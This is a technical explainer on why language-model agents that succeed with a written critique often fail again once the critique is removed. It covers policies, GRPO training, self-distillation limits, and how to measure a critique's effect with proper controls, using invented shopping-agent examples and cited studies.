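# Why language-model agents that succeed with critique can fail again without it

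## How an agent uses a critique, and why it can fail again afterwards

A language-model agent is a language model that issues commands to an outside environment and reads the results, for example to search a shop, edit code or look up facts. Such an agent will often fail a task, succeed once someone explains the mistake, and fail the same task again when the explanation is removed. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe this pattern in *ICRL* using two probability distributions, one for the model's behaviour with the explanation in its input and one for its behaviour without it. The repeat failure is unsurprising if nobody has retrained the model in between. It is harder to see why the agent can still fail after the model has been trained on the attempts that succeeded.

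### Agents, policies and critiques

The request that starts a task is the *query*, written q. The agent responds with an action, the environment returns an observation such as a page of search results, and the exchange continues until the agent finishes or runs out of turns. The record of the query, actions and observations is a *trajectory*. An evaluator, which may be a person or a few lines of code, gives the trajectory a numerical score called the *reward*. Lin and colleagues use rewards from 0 to 1, where 1 means complete success.

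The model inside the agent predicts text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token from its *weights*, the numbers set by training, and its *context*, all the text it is currently given: the query, the trajectory so far and anything anyone has added. This assignment of probabilities is its *policy*, π. A program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again, building the agent's actions token by token.

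A *critique*, c, is text that points out what was wrong with a particular attempt or how to fix it. It may come from a person, a program, another model or the model itself. In one example from Lin and colleagues, an agent had to cool an apple and put it in a microwave, but it kept trying to cool the apple at the sink. The critique began "Use fridge for cooling, not sink."

Here y is the model's output, and the vertical bar means "given". The *critique-free policy*, π(y | q), is the model's behaviour given the query alone, and the *critique-guided policy*, π(y | q, c), is its behaviour when the context also includes the critique. The same weights produce both policies.

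### An invented example: the waterproof jacket

Suppose a user asks a shopping agent for a waterproof jacket under 80 dollars. The agent searches, opens the top result and buys a waterproof jacket for 95 dollars. The user writes "Filter by price first", and the agent tries again with that sentence in its context. It sets the filter and buys a jacket for 72 dollars. The next day the user opens a new session and types the original request, and the agent buys the 95-dollar jacket again.

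Researchers run agents on tasks much like this one. *WebShop* (2022) is a simulated online store in which an agent reads a shopping instruction and must buy a matching product. If the product is the right type, the reward is the fraction of the listed requirements it meets, including the price limit. The 95-dollar jacket is waterproof but over the price limit, so it meets one of the two requirements and earns 0.5. Only a reward of 1 counts as success.

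The decisive moment comes on the results page. For simplicity, treat each possible action there as a single token, and suppose the model assigns these probabilities:

| Next action | Query only | Query and critique | Fresh session, query only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the top result (95 dollars) | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Set the price filter | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Anything else | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

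The critique raised the filter's probability from 0.20 to 0.90 by changing the context, while the weights stayed the same. The advice was stored only in that context. In the fresh session, the context is again just the query and the results page, so the filter's probability returns to 0.20. If the model is unchanged, the second failure needs no further explanation.

The table also shows why the agent can fail again but is not certain to. Without the critique, it sets the filter in about one session out of five, so a single new session is weak evidence either way. The agent will make the same mistake every time only if the program always picks the most probable token.

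Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found this effect when testing how a program should respond when an agent's command fails. One common remedy is to delete the failed attempt and retry from a clean context, but this restores the context that produced the mistake. Across six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters (weights), the remedy made exact repeats of the failed command 2.6 times as common and did not change the task success rate.

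Keeping feedback in the context does not guarantee improvement either. When Gumaan left the failed command and its error message in the record, as most agent software does, the probability of repeating that command, measured over a fixed set of candidates, rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Most of this effect came from having the command's wording available to copy, since replacing the wording with a description of the failure removed 76% of it. The critique "Filter by price first" at least avoids quoting the bad click. Gumaan's models are far smaller than those usually deployed as agents, so the numbers may not carry over, but they are a reason not to assume that every record of a mistake works as a correction.

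### A change of weights that never happens

There is a precise sense in which a critique acts like a temporary retraining. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, studied the transformer block, the repeated unit from which language models are built. A block contains an attention layer, which gathers information from the context, followed by a small network whose first step multiplies the result by a weight matrix W. Let a be the attention layer's output at some token when the critique is absent, and a + δ its output when the critique is present. Now define

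ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖².

Multiplying out gives (W + ΔW)a = Wa + Wδ = W(a + δ). So the block using W + ΔW without the critique produces exactly the same output as the block using W with the critique. Dherin and colleagues extend this simplest version of the result to stacks of blocks.

This update is a mathematical equivalent of what the model does. The computer never carries it out, and W stays unchanged in memory. Without the critique, δ is zero, so ΔW is also zero. Saving ΔW would not preserve the critique's effect, because ΔW depends on a, which differs from token to token, so the ΔW that replaces the critique at one token is generally wrong for the next.

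*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma et al., 2026), a survey of language feedback for agents, sorts methods by the same distinction. A comment like "try dividing by 2, not 4" changes what the agent does in one episode but leaves the model's weights unchanged, while feedback used in training changes the weights and so affects every later interaction. A program can save a critique and paste it into future contexts, but the agent is still using π(y | q, c), the model with the critique in its context.

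### Self-Refine and Reflexion

Methods that improve answers through written criticism, without any training, became popular in 2023. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had one model write a draft, criticise it and revise it, keeping every earlier draft and comment in the prompt. Across seven tasks, the revised outputs scored about 20 percentage points higher on average than the model's ordinary ones, but the gains in mathematics were at most 0.2 points. The models could rarely tell that a solution contained an error, and ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases.

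*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to agents that try the same task several times. After a failure, the model writes a short reflection, which a memory buffer carries into the next attempt's context. In one household task, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug from desk 1, where the lamp also stood, but then moved to desk 2 and tried twice to use the lamp from there, without success. Its reflection recorded that the lamp was on desk 1, and on the next trial it went straight to desk 1 and succeeded. The agent completed 130 of 134 tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. On *WebShop*, it showed no sign of improvement after four trials, and its reflections were not helpful.

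Shinn and colleagues call their method reinforcement, but they state that it does not change the model's weights. The agent stores its reflections in a buffer, which usually holds one to three. Once a reflection drops out of the buffer, the model retains nothing from it, so an agent that knew where a lamp was has to search the room again.

Before either method appeared, Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) observed in *Learning by Distilling Context* that the benefits of instructions and worked reasoning "disappear when the context tokens are gone". Lin and colleagues make the same point about critiques. They call the missing step *internalisation*, a lasting change in the weights that, because of what the critiques contained, helps the agent succeed more often without them.

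### How training changes the weights

Reinforcement learning is one way to produce a lasting change. The agent attempts a task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and an algorithm calculates how a tiny change to each weight would affect the probability of the tokens the agent produced. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make those tokens more probable if the attempt went better than expected, or less probable if it went worse. The *advantage* measures how much better or worse the attempt went than expected, and it sets the size and direction of the adjustment.

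Some algorithms train an additional network to estimate what reward to expect. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, avoids this by having the model attempt the same query several times and comparing the attempts with one another. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with its peers from the same prompt. The formula is

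advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If an agent makes four unaided attempts at the jacket task, and happens to set the filter in one but buys the 95-dollar jacket in the other three, the rewards are 1 for the success and 0 for each failure. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successful attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure gets about −0.58. GRPO applies an attempt's advantage to every token in it. A failed attempt therefore lowers the probability of a sensible search for "waterproof jacket" along with that of the bad purchase, and such accidents average out only over many groups. GRPO also limits how far one round of updates can move any token's probability.

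If all four attempts fail, every reward is 0 and equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. If each attempt has a 0.20 chance of setting the filter, and success depends only on that, this happens in about 41% of groups of four. Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* that such a group may still contain useful evidence about what went wrong that the identical scores don't capture. Critiques look attractive here because they can turn some of those failures into successes that the model might learn from.

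*Distillation* trains one model, the student, to imitate the output of another, the teacher. In *self-distillation*, the same model is both teacher and student, but only the teacher's prompt includes extra context. In one experiment by Snell and colleagues, the teacher saw a description of the task with examples, while the student saw only the bare input. Training raised the student's score, which measures overlap with reference answers, from 9.0 to 34.7, compared with 43.4 for the teacher. So training can move much of a context's effect into the weights, at least when the same instructions apply to every input of a task. This is harder with a critique that addresses one particular attempt.

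Distillation needs a measure of how far the student is from the teacher, and the usual choice is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. For each possible next token, take the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's, multiply by the teacher's probability, and add up the results. With the critique-guided policy from the jacket table as teacher and the critique-free policy as student, this gives

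0.90 ln(0.90/0.20) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.70) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.10) ≈ 1.19.

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree. If training moved the student's probabilities to 0.12 for the top result, 0.80 for the filter and 0.08 for anything else, the divergence would fall to about 0.04. Swapping teacher and student gives a different number (1.62 for the original table). GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* uses KL divergence differently, as a penalty that limits how far the model drifts from a reference copy of itself.

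### Why training on the successes may not help

Rewarding an agent for succeeding with a critique can do little to improve its performance without one. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model make an attempt, receive feedback and try again, and used reinforcement learning to maximise the total reward over the attempts. Performance on the second attempt improved, but there was little gain on the first, which is the one that matters to a user who wants a good answer straight away.

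The total includes the first attempt's reward, but it can rise even if only the second attempt improves. In the jacket example, training might make the agent better at using the critique, raising the filter's probability from 0.90 to 0.99 when the critique is present, but leave that probability near 0.20 when the critique is absent. Because the same weights produce both policies, some of the improvement may carry over from π(y | q, c) to π(y | q), but the objective does not require this, and experiments are needed to measure how much carries over.

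One possible fix is to delete the critique from the record and train the model to produce the successful trajectory from the query alone. This trains the critique-free policy, as intended, but on text the model generated while it could see the critique. The guided agent may have opened with "As suggested, I will filter first", which makes no sense without a suggestion. Lin and colleagues argue that treating such trajectories as if the critique-free policy had produced them biases the update. Their method reduces the influence of tokens that were likely only because of the critique.

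## Measuring how much a critique helps

For a model whose weights do not change, the *critique gap* is the success rate with a critique minus the success rate without one, on the same queries and with the same number of attempts. The number of attempts must match because a critique comments on a failed attempt, so an agent that receives one gets at least two tries. Comparing its final score with its score after a single try attributes to the critique any improvement that a second try alone would have produced.

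### An invented example: 100 queries

Suppose an agent attempts 100 queries and solves 40. Researchers then retry the 60 failures in three separate ways, always with the same model:

| Retry of the 60 failures | Solved | Total, with the original 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Blind retry (the query alone) | 12 | 52 |
| Retry with a critique | 36 | 76 |
| Fresh attempt after removing the critique | 13 | 53 |

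A second attempt with a critique raised success from 40% to 76%, but a second attempt without one would have raised it to 52%. The critique therefore accounts for 24 of the 36 points gained. Measured only on the 60 queries that failed at first, the same result is 60% against 20%, a gap of 40 points, so readers can't interpret a reported gap without knowing which queries it covers.

The fresh attempts solve 13 queries, and the blind retry solves 12. An unchanged model has the same context in both cases, so its chance of success is the same, and two counts of this size will often differ by four or five through luck. The 24-point gap is much larger than that, though a rough 95% interval for it runs from 14 to 34 points.

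### Why some failures recover by chance

The agent may be able to solve some of the 60 retried queries, even though it failed them all once. Suppose that of the 100 queries, the agent always solves 20, never solves 30, and solves each of the other 50 with probability 0.4. On the first attempt it solves 20 + 20 = 40 on average. The 60 failures are then the 30 queries it never solves and 30 uncertain ones that it failed by chance. A blind retry solves 0.4 × 30 = 12 of them on average, even though the agent has not improved. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*.

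The number of failures that a blind retry, one without a critique, would recover depends on the mix of queries. If an agent had a 0.4 chance of solving each of 100 queries, it would fail 60 on the first attempt and recover 24 of those on a retry, on average. If it always solved the same 40 and never solved the rest, a retry would recover none. The first success rate is 40% in both cases, so researchers have to run the retries to measure the blind recovery rate and cannot calculate it from the first success rate alone.

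Luck matters even more for a single query. An agent with a 30% success rate on a query fails it 70% of the time, so it will probably fail again even after succeeding with a critique. If training had doubled the success rate to 60%, the agent would still fail 40% of the time. Even when the critique has no effect, the probability of failing, succeeding with the critique and failing again is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 15%. Twenty fresh attempts would be far more informative than one, since they would produce about 6 successes at a 30% success rate and about 12 at 60%.

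### The controls

A blind retry matches the number of attempts, but a retry with a critique differs from it in other ways too. The model knows that it failed, it has more text to read, and its failed attempt is often still in the context. Each of these could change the result whatever the critique says, so a careful experiment needs several comparisons:

| Control | What the context contains | What it measures |
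|---|---|---|
| Blind retry | The query alone | The benefit of another attempt |
| Told only "incorrect" | The failed attempt and a verdict | The benefit of knowing that the attempt failed |
| Irrelevant comment | The failed attempt and a comment of similar form with no useful content | The effect of extra text |
| Fresh attempt after removal | The query alone, in a new session | Whether anything from the critique remains |

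*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a bare verdict in place of a specific critique: "Your solution contains errors. Check the previous reasoning and redo it."

A blind retry also needs some randomness in token sampling. Without it, the retry can repeat the same failure every time, leaving the control with a score of zero. Almost any comment, even a useless one, could then beat the control by pushing the agent onto a different path.

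In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) ran most of these comparisons on three small code models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The test set was 290 task-model pairs for which eight earlier programs had all failed. Each pair got four new tries under each condition, and a program counted as a solution only if it also passed tests the model had not seen.

| What the model saw besides the task | Pairs solved, out of 290 |
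|---|---|
| Nothing (blind retry) | 26 |
| A failed program | 8 |
| A failed program and generic bullet points | 11 |
| A failed program and facts from running it | 26 |

The facts led to 15 more solutions than the generic bullet points, so their content mattered, but they did no better than a blind retry. The most likely explanation is that showing the failed program hurt performance and the facts made up for it. İşcan warns that a tie in one sample does not prove the two methods are equally good. The results do show how a critique can beat an irrelevant comment and still be no better than starting again.

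When a critique doesn't help, the critique may be poor or the model may have used it badly. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) separates these explanations by using the same fixed rules to generate the feedback and grade the result. This makes the feedback correct and complete, so any failed revision is due to how the model used it.

### How a recorded failure can make things worse

Gumaan's experiment with failed tool calls suggests why showing a failed attempt can do harm. Let C be the context before the attempt, a the failed call and e the error message. The experiment measures

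G = ln π(a | C) − ln π(a | C, a, e).

A positive G means that the record of the failure made the same call less likely, as an agent's designer would hope. In simulated office tasks, G was negative for all six models, averaging about −1.03 *nats* (units of natural logarithm) per token of the call. The record therefore made each token of the failed call about 2.8 times as likely on average (e^1.03 ≈ 2.8). The effect per token was about the same size when the models repaired short Python programs.

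When Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that the call had been recorded, 83% of the effect remained, so the content of the message contributed little. The fuller description removed 76% of the effect, but a bare note that attempt 1 had failed worked at least as well, which suggests that the improvement came mostly from removing the quotation. Instructing the models not to repeat failed calls barely changed the probability that they would.

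When one of the six models worked through 24 tasks by itself, exact repeats made up 31% of its failed actions without descriptions of the failures and 16% with them. The sample is so small that this difference could be due to chance. The descriptions did not increase the share of tasks the model completed.

A follow-up on board games and puzzles makes the result look less general. In *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, Gumaan (2026) tested eight small models and found that four clearly became more likely to repeat a failed move, while one became less likely to. Once a failed move was on record, it became more likely if the model would not have chosen it before, and less likely if the model had been about to play it. The earlier experiment may therefore overstate the problem for an agent's own mistakes, because it used calls that Gumaan had made by corrupting correct ones, for instance by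 dropping an argument, and the models had rarely favoured these. Even so, when the program always took the most probable token, the models repeated 38% of the failed moves they had been likely to play.

In the tool-call experiment, larger models within each family showed this tendency less strongly. The evidence on feedback is more favourable for much larger models.

### How well larger models use feedback

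*Pass@K* is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in K independent attempts. Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) introduced *Seq@K*, the share it solves within K attempts when it receives feedback after each failure and can see its earlier attempts. Both measures allow K attempts, so subtracting Pass@K from Seq@K gives a critique gap, the gain over retrying without feedback or access to earlier attempts.

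They tested 16 models on seven benchmarks. These are the results for four models on 40 programming tasks from HumanEval Pro, with five attempts per task:

| Model | Independent attempts | Told only that the code failed | Shown failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0% | 33.3% | 89.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2% | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5% | 32.5% | 45.8% |

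With independent attempts, the models were within 11 points of one another. With details of the failed tests, their gains ranged from 13 points for Qwen3 Coder Flash to 64 for Gemini 3 Flash. Sonnet 4.6 gained 62 points, about 26 of them from a message saying only that the code had failed, presumably because it could find many of its own bugs once told of the failure. Qwen3 Coder Flash gained nothing from that message. The test details include the expected output for up to two failed tests, so they reveal part of what the grader checks.

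Bare verdicts were less useful on CLBench DKR, a set of specialist tasks in which a grader checks each answer against a list of criteria. Yen and colleagues took the criteria that a model's first answer failed and counted how many its best later answer met. Independent retries, made without any feedback, repaired 36.5% of them. Telling the model only that it had failed gave 34.4%, and critiques from a model without access to the criteria gave 36.8%. Critiques from a model with access to the criteria gave 73.8%. Without the independent retries for comparison, the uninformed critiques might have appeared to repair over a third of the failures, although they added almost nothing on average.

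Using feedback well also seems to be a different ability from solving tasks by repeated sampling. Across 26 model-benchmark pairs, gains from extra independent attempts had a correlation of −0.08 with gains from attempts with feedback. The 95% interval runs from −0.47 to 0.31, so a moderate correlation in either direction is still possible.

### Unchanged and off-target revisions

Some models barely respond to feedback. In the programming tasks, Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted the code that had just failed in 48% of its revisions, and DeepSeek V3.2 did so in 6%. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never did.

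In one case the tests called a function named any_account_below_zero, a name that appeared in the feedback but not in the task description. Sonnet 4.6 renamed its function and passed on the second attempt. Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted its original code on its second and third attempts. On the fourth, it noted the mismatch but blamed a copying error in the task and kept the old name. On the fifth, it submitted the original code again.

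In other revisions, the model changes the wrong part of its answer. In one task, GPT-5.2 played an adviser on side jobs and had instructions to decline unrelated questions. A user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant. According to the feedback, GPT-5.2 should have declined. In each revision it still answered the question and changed only the side job it recommended, from live event painting to pet portraits and then to painting commissions. It failed all five attempts for the same reason. Gemini 3 Flash, given the same kind of feedback on this task, added the refusal on its third attempt and passed on its fourth.

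To see how common such cases are, Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 842 revisions from four benchmarks. It rated 44% as addressing all of the feedback, 34% some of it and 22% none. A second model chose the same category for 80% of a sample, so the percentages are approximate.

A revision can also do everything the feedback asks and still fail because it breaks something that was right before. In a review of a podcast's ethics, GPT-5.2 cut the number of failed requirements from four to one over four attempts. Its fifth attempt met the remaining requirement but broke another that it had recently fixed. The critique gap counts this run as a failure, just as it would if the model had ignored every comment, so it is worth reading some of the revisions as well as counting successes.

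### One robot task, with and without the critique

In *AgentRoboCritic*, Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026) describe a small controlled comparison in which GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model, operated a simulated robot. The robot had to pick up a spray bottle and water a plant, and the first attempt ran out of time. The researchers then ran two new attempts with the same model, random seed and starting position. In both, they told the model that the previous attempt had failed and gave it three notes it had written during that attempt about what it was trying to do. In only one, they also gave it a critique of the three actions those notes described. The critique's first comment was that the nozzle still faced away from the plant after the robot turned the bottle.

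Without the critique, the robot pulled the trigger while the bottle pointed away from the plant, and failed. With it, the robot eventually pushed the neck of the bottle towards the plant and succeeded. The control is a good one because the two contexts differ only in the critique, and the robot without it made the mistake that the critique described. But this is one pair of runs. If each attempt had a 30% chance of success regardless of the critique, the critique-guided attempt would succeed and the control would fail 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of the time. The pair is therefore very weak evidence of how often a critique helps, though it illustrates how one might.

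### Testing again after the critique is gone

The most direct test of whether agents fail again without critique would take queries that an agent failed and then solved with a critique, and rerun them without it on the unchanged model. Lin and colleagues give this second failure as the motivation for *ICRL*, but do not include such a test in their main experiments or appendices. Yen and colleagues stop each run at the first success, and Du and colleagues did not repeat the successful robot attempt without the critique.

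Gumaan's clean retries come closer. They raised exact repeats from 31% to 80% of failed actions. Those runs used one 0.5-billion-parameter model, and the program always picked the most probable token. The agent also had not solved the task with the feedback before losing it, so the retries returned it to an earlier context after a failure.

The main reason to expect an unchanged model to return to its old success rate is therefore that the same weights and the same context give the same probabilities. A re-test is still a useful check on the experiment, because the program around the model may have saved notes or kept earlier messages, and a coding agent may have left corrected files behind. A success rate well above that of a blind retry would be a reason to look for leftovers like these.

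The comparison has to use the same queries. In the invented example, researchers might re-test only the 36 queries the agent solved with the critique. These are probably easier than the 24 it still failed, so the agent may solve more than 20% of them unaided even if it has kept nothing from the critique. The right baseline is its blind success rate on those 36, preferably over several attempts at each. Tests after training need the same baseline, because the weights have changed and a higher unaided success rate could mean the agent has learned something.

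## What a critique tells the model that the query does not

Whether an agent can learn to succeed without a critique depends on what information the critique supplied. If the critique repeats a price limit already stated in the request, a better model would not have needed it. But if it describes one customer's taste, it may contain information that no amount of training on other requests would reveal.

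### Four things a critique can supply

Suppose the jacket must cost under 80 dollars including delivery. The agent sets the price filter and buys the 72-dollar jacket, but the shop charges 12 dollars for delivery, so the total is 84. Critiques of this agent's attempts could supply very different things:

| What the critique supplies | Example | What the agent could learn to do unaided |
|---|---|---|
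| A reminder | "You ignored my price limit" | Check the limit before buying |
| A fact it could find | "Delivery costs 12 dollars" | Open the delivery page before buying |
| A fact it cannot find | "I wanted the women's cut" | Ask, or choose what most customers want |
| The answer | "Buy item 4417" | Memorise the item, or work out why it is right |

When a critique is a reminder, the agent needs to learn to act on information that was already in the context. The delivery charge is not in the query, but the agent could have found it by opening a page. If it memorised "delivery costs 12 dollars", it would be wrong in most other shops, and in this one once the price changed. It needs to learn to look the charge up. But an agent that has just read the charge in a critique has no reason to do so, and its successful attempt may not contain the action it needs to learn.

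A critique can reveal a user's preference that the query does not mention. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. They had a model judge whether comments from real conversations should apply to every future user with the same question, and it judged that 47.9% of them should. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of these judgements. Much of the rest could help an assistant that remembers individual users, but a model would not improve by giving everyone vegan recipes.

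A critique that contains the answer makes success easy but may not teach the model how to work the answer out. *Feedback Friction* (2025) therefore keeps the answer out of the feedback. The model that writes the feedback sees the correct answer and, where one exists, a worked solution, but is told not to reveal the answer. The researchers also mask the answer wherever it appears in the feedback, including the letter of the correct option in multiple-choice questions.

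The same comment can be a reminder to one model and new information to another. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good responses to difficult requests, for example by naming the wrong programming library, and asked two models to improve the responses. The table gives the share of planted errors that each model repaired, with the two vaguer kinds of feedback tested on a smaller sample:

| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
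|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Gemini 3 Flash repaired most of the errors when asked only to improve the response, so it didn't need most of these critiques. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, gained 32 points when told how to fix the error but only 10 when told that there was one. It presumably lacked either the knowledge or the ability to find the mistake by itself.

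### Critiques that the model writes itself

A model that criticises its own attempt has only its weights, the query and the record of the attempt to work from. By the *data-processing inequality*, computing from these inputs cannot add information about the outside world. If the agent never opened the delivery page and its weights hold nothing about this shop, it can write "check the delivery charge" but could only guess that the charge is 12 dollars. Tayal and colleagues observe that when an error comes from a gap in the model's knowledge, its own feedback cannot identify the missing information.

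For agents, though, the record of an attempt includes whatever the environment revealed. Everything in the *Reflexion* agent's note about the lamp was already in the trajectory, but some of it was not in the query.

Self-critique can also help without adding information, because it adds computation. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) observe that models are often better at checking answers than at producing them. For example, finding a model's most probable response can be computationally intractable, while calculating the probability of a given response is easy. They had models generate many responses, then trained each model on those to which it assigned the highest probability. Performance improved with no outside feedback. Training can therefore turn extra computation into a lasting change in a model's weights, provided that the model's own scores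 tend to favour correct responses.

Those scores are less reliable where the model needs help. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to choose between pairs of revisions by Qwen3-8B in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the error. Gemini chose correctly in 87.7% of cases where it could have fixed the error unaided, and in 72.2% of cases where it had needed feedback itself. A model can therefore often recognise a correction that it could not produce without feedback.

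### What a student can copy from a teacher with a critique

*Privileged information* is anything available during training but not when the model is used, such as a critique or a reference solution. In self-distillation, only the teacher receives it, which limits what the student can imitate.

Let h be the query and the text so far, which is everything the student can see. Let T_c(a) be the probability that the teacher with critique c gives to the next token a, and let S(a) be the student's probability for the same token. Several critiques may be possible given h, and the student has to use the same S for all of them. Let M(a) be the average of T_c(a) over those critiques, weighted by how likely each one is.

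Training tries to minimise the average KL divergence from teacher to student. The logarithm inside it splits in two:

ln(T_c / S) = ln(T_c / M) + ln(M / S).

The last term is the same for every critique, so averaging over critiques replaces the teacher's probabilities there with M. This leaves

average KL(T_c ‖ S) = average KL(T_c ‖ M) + KL(M ‖ S).

Only the last part depends on the student, and it is zero when S equals M, so the best the student can do is match the average teacher. The remaining part is the *mutual information* between the teacher's next token and the critique, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) and *PAST* (Feng, Feng and Chen, 2026) both prove this result.

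To see it in numbers, suppose half of the customers who send the jacket request want the women's cut and half want the men's, and the request doesn't mention it. With the critique "I wanted the women's cut", the teacher chooses that cut with probability 0.9. With the opposite critique, it chooses it with probability 0.1. The average is 0.5, so an ideal student picks a cut at random. Its loss is then

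0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats

for either critique. A student that instead chose the women's cut with probability 0.7 would have an average loss of about 0.46, made up of the same 0.37 and another 0.09 for its distance from the average. Training can remove the 0.09 and nothing more. The teacher satisfies 90% of these customers, and the best student it can produce satisfies 50%.

The best student is also less certain than its teacher. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) proves that this holds in general, because an average of several distributions is at least as spread out as the individual distributions are on average.

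The result is exact only for the plain KL objective. Many implementations cap how much each possible token can contribute to the loss, and Hossain and colleagues found that the cap removed over 90% of the loss's positive part. Reversing the divergence also changes the average from an arithmetic mean to a rescaled geometric one. Neither change gives the student access to the critique, but with either one, the remaining loss will not match the formula.

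### A perfect teacher that teaches nothing

Feng and colleagues construct a case in which a teacher always succeeds but passes on none of its ability.

The task is to write a string of T bits, and a checker accepts only strings whose bits are all the same. The student picks every bit by tossing a fair coin. The checker accepts two of the 2^T strings, so the student succeeds with probability 2/2^T = 2^(1−T). For T = 10 this is 1 in 512.

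Now the student writes a string, and the teacher sees the whole string as privileged information. At every position, the teacher gives probability 1 to the value of the string's last bit. If the teacher wrote a string by itself, it would repeat the same bit ten times and always pass.

In self-distillation, however, the teacher scores the student's string. If T = 3 and the student writes 0, 1, 1, the last bit is 1, so the teacher recommends 1 at the start, 1 after "0" and 1 after "01". If the student writes 0, 1, 0, which is equally likely, the teacher recommends 0 in all three places. The student can't tell these cases apart until the string is finished, so the average recommendation is half 0 and half 1 at every position, which matches what the student already does. Exact distillation therefore changes nothing, and with T = 10 the student still succeeds 0.2% of the time while its teacher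 succeeds every time.

The teacher and student disagree strongly throughout. The remaining loss is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, at every bit, and the student cannot learn to reduce it. A large divergence between a model with a critique and the same model without one therefore does not guarantee that the critique contains anything the student can learn.

The example is artificial, and the student does not need the hidden bit. It could choose its first bit at random and copy it from then on, which would also succeed every time. It would learn to do this by training on strings the teacher had written, because each bit in those strings matches the one before. It doesn't learn this when the teacher comments on the student's own strings, because the recommended bit then has no connection to anything written so far. The counterexample therefore shows that a successful teacher is not guaranteed to improve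 its student, but it doesn't show that the task is unlearnable or that other training methods would fail.

### When part of the lesson survives

Averaging does less damage when different critiques shift the agent's behavior in the same direction. Suppose that without critique, the agent sets the price filter with probability 0.2 and otherwise opens the top result. It goes on to succeed 90% of the time after setting the filter and 10% of the time after opening the top result, so its success rate is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%.

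Half of the critiques concern the price and raise the teacher's probability of setting the filter from 0.2 to 0.9. The rest leave it at 0.2. Averaged over all critiques, the probability is 0.55, and a student that matches this average succeeds 54% of the time. That is a gain of 28 points, compared with 56 if every critique had concerned the price.

Feng and colleagues prove the general version. They score each possible next token by the probability of eventual success if the old student finishes the attempt from there. By this measure, the gain from following the average teacher for one token equals the average of the gains from following the individual teachers, so the average teacher still helps when that average is positive. They also show that moving the whole policy a small enough distance towards a student that follows the average teacher improves its success rate, provided the gains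 add up to a positive total over the states that the old student visits. A large move is not guaranteed to improve it.

In the bit-string task, the gains cancel out because the teacher recommends 0 and 1 equally often after the student has written "0", and only a recommendation of 0 keeps success possible.

The proof also assumes that a token is equally good whichever critique the teacher saw. This fails in the example of the two jacket cuts. Each teacher improves the outcome for its own customer, but the average teacher is no better than chance because the right choice depends on a fact about the customer that the student cannot see. The assumption fits critiques that correct a general mistake, such as ignoring the price limit, much better than critiques that report a personal preference.

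### A single query can be memorised

The limit on imitation applies only when more than one critique is possible for what the student sees. Many training sets pair each query with exactly one reference solution, so the query determines the privileged information. The average teacher is then the same as the only teacher, and the mutual information is zero. A student with enough capacity could match the teacher perfectly by memorising the reference solution for each query.

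Yang and colleagues argue that the reference should count as uncertain even in this case, because the student cannot see it or derive it with certainty from the query. But Hossain and colleagues note that a sufficiently capable student could infer something about the reference from the problem, so they restrict their result to information that the student does not recover.

The limit seems to apply mainly to new queries, where the student must rely on whatever the queries have in common, and much less to the training queries. Suppose 200 customers each send a jacket request signed with their name, and each receives a critique about the cut they wanted. After enough training, the student could memorize all 200 preferences and reach zero loss. When customer 201 writes, the student would again choose at random, unless names happen to predict the cut. Yang and colleagues argue that pressure to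 memorize links between queries and their references also causes leakage, in which a trained model acts as if it could see a reference that is no longer there.

### The imitation gap in robotics

Researchers who train robots and game-playing agents met this problem before it arose for language models. It is often convenient to train an agent to imitate an expert program that knows the full map, even though the agent will see only what is near it. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the difference between the expert's behaviour and what the agent learns the *imitation gap*, and prove that the agent learns the expert's average behaviour over all the situations it cannot tell apart.

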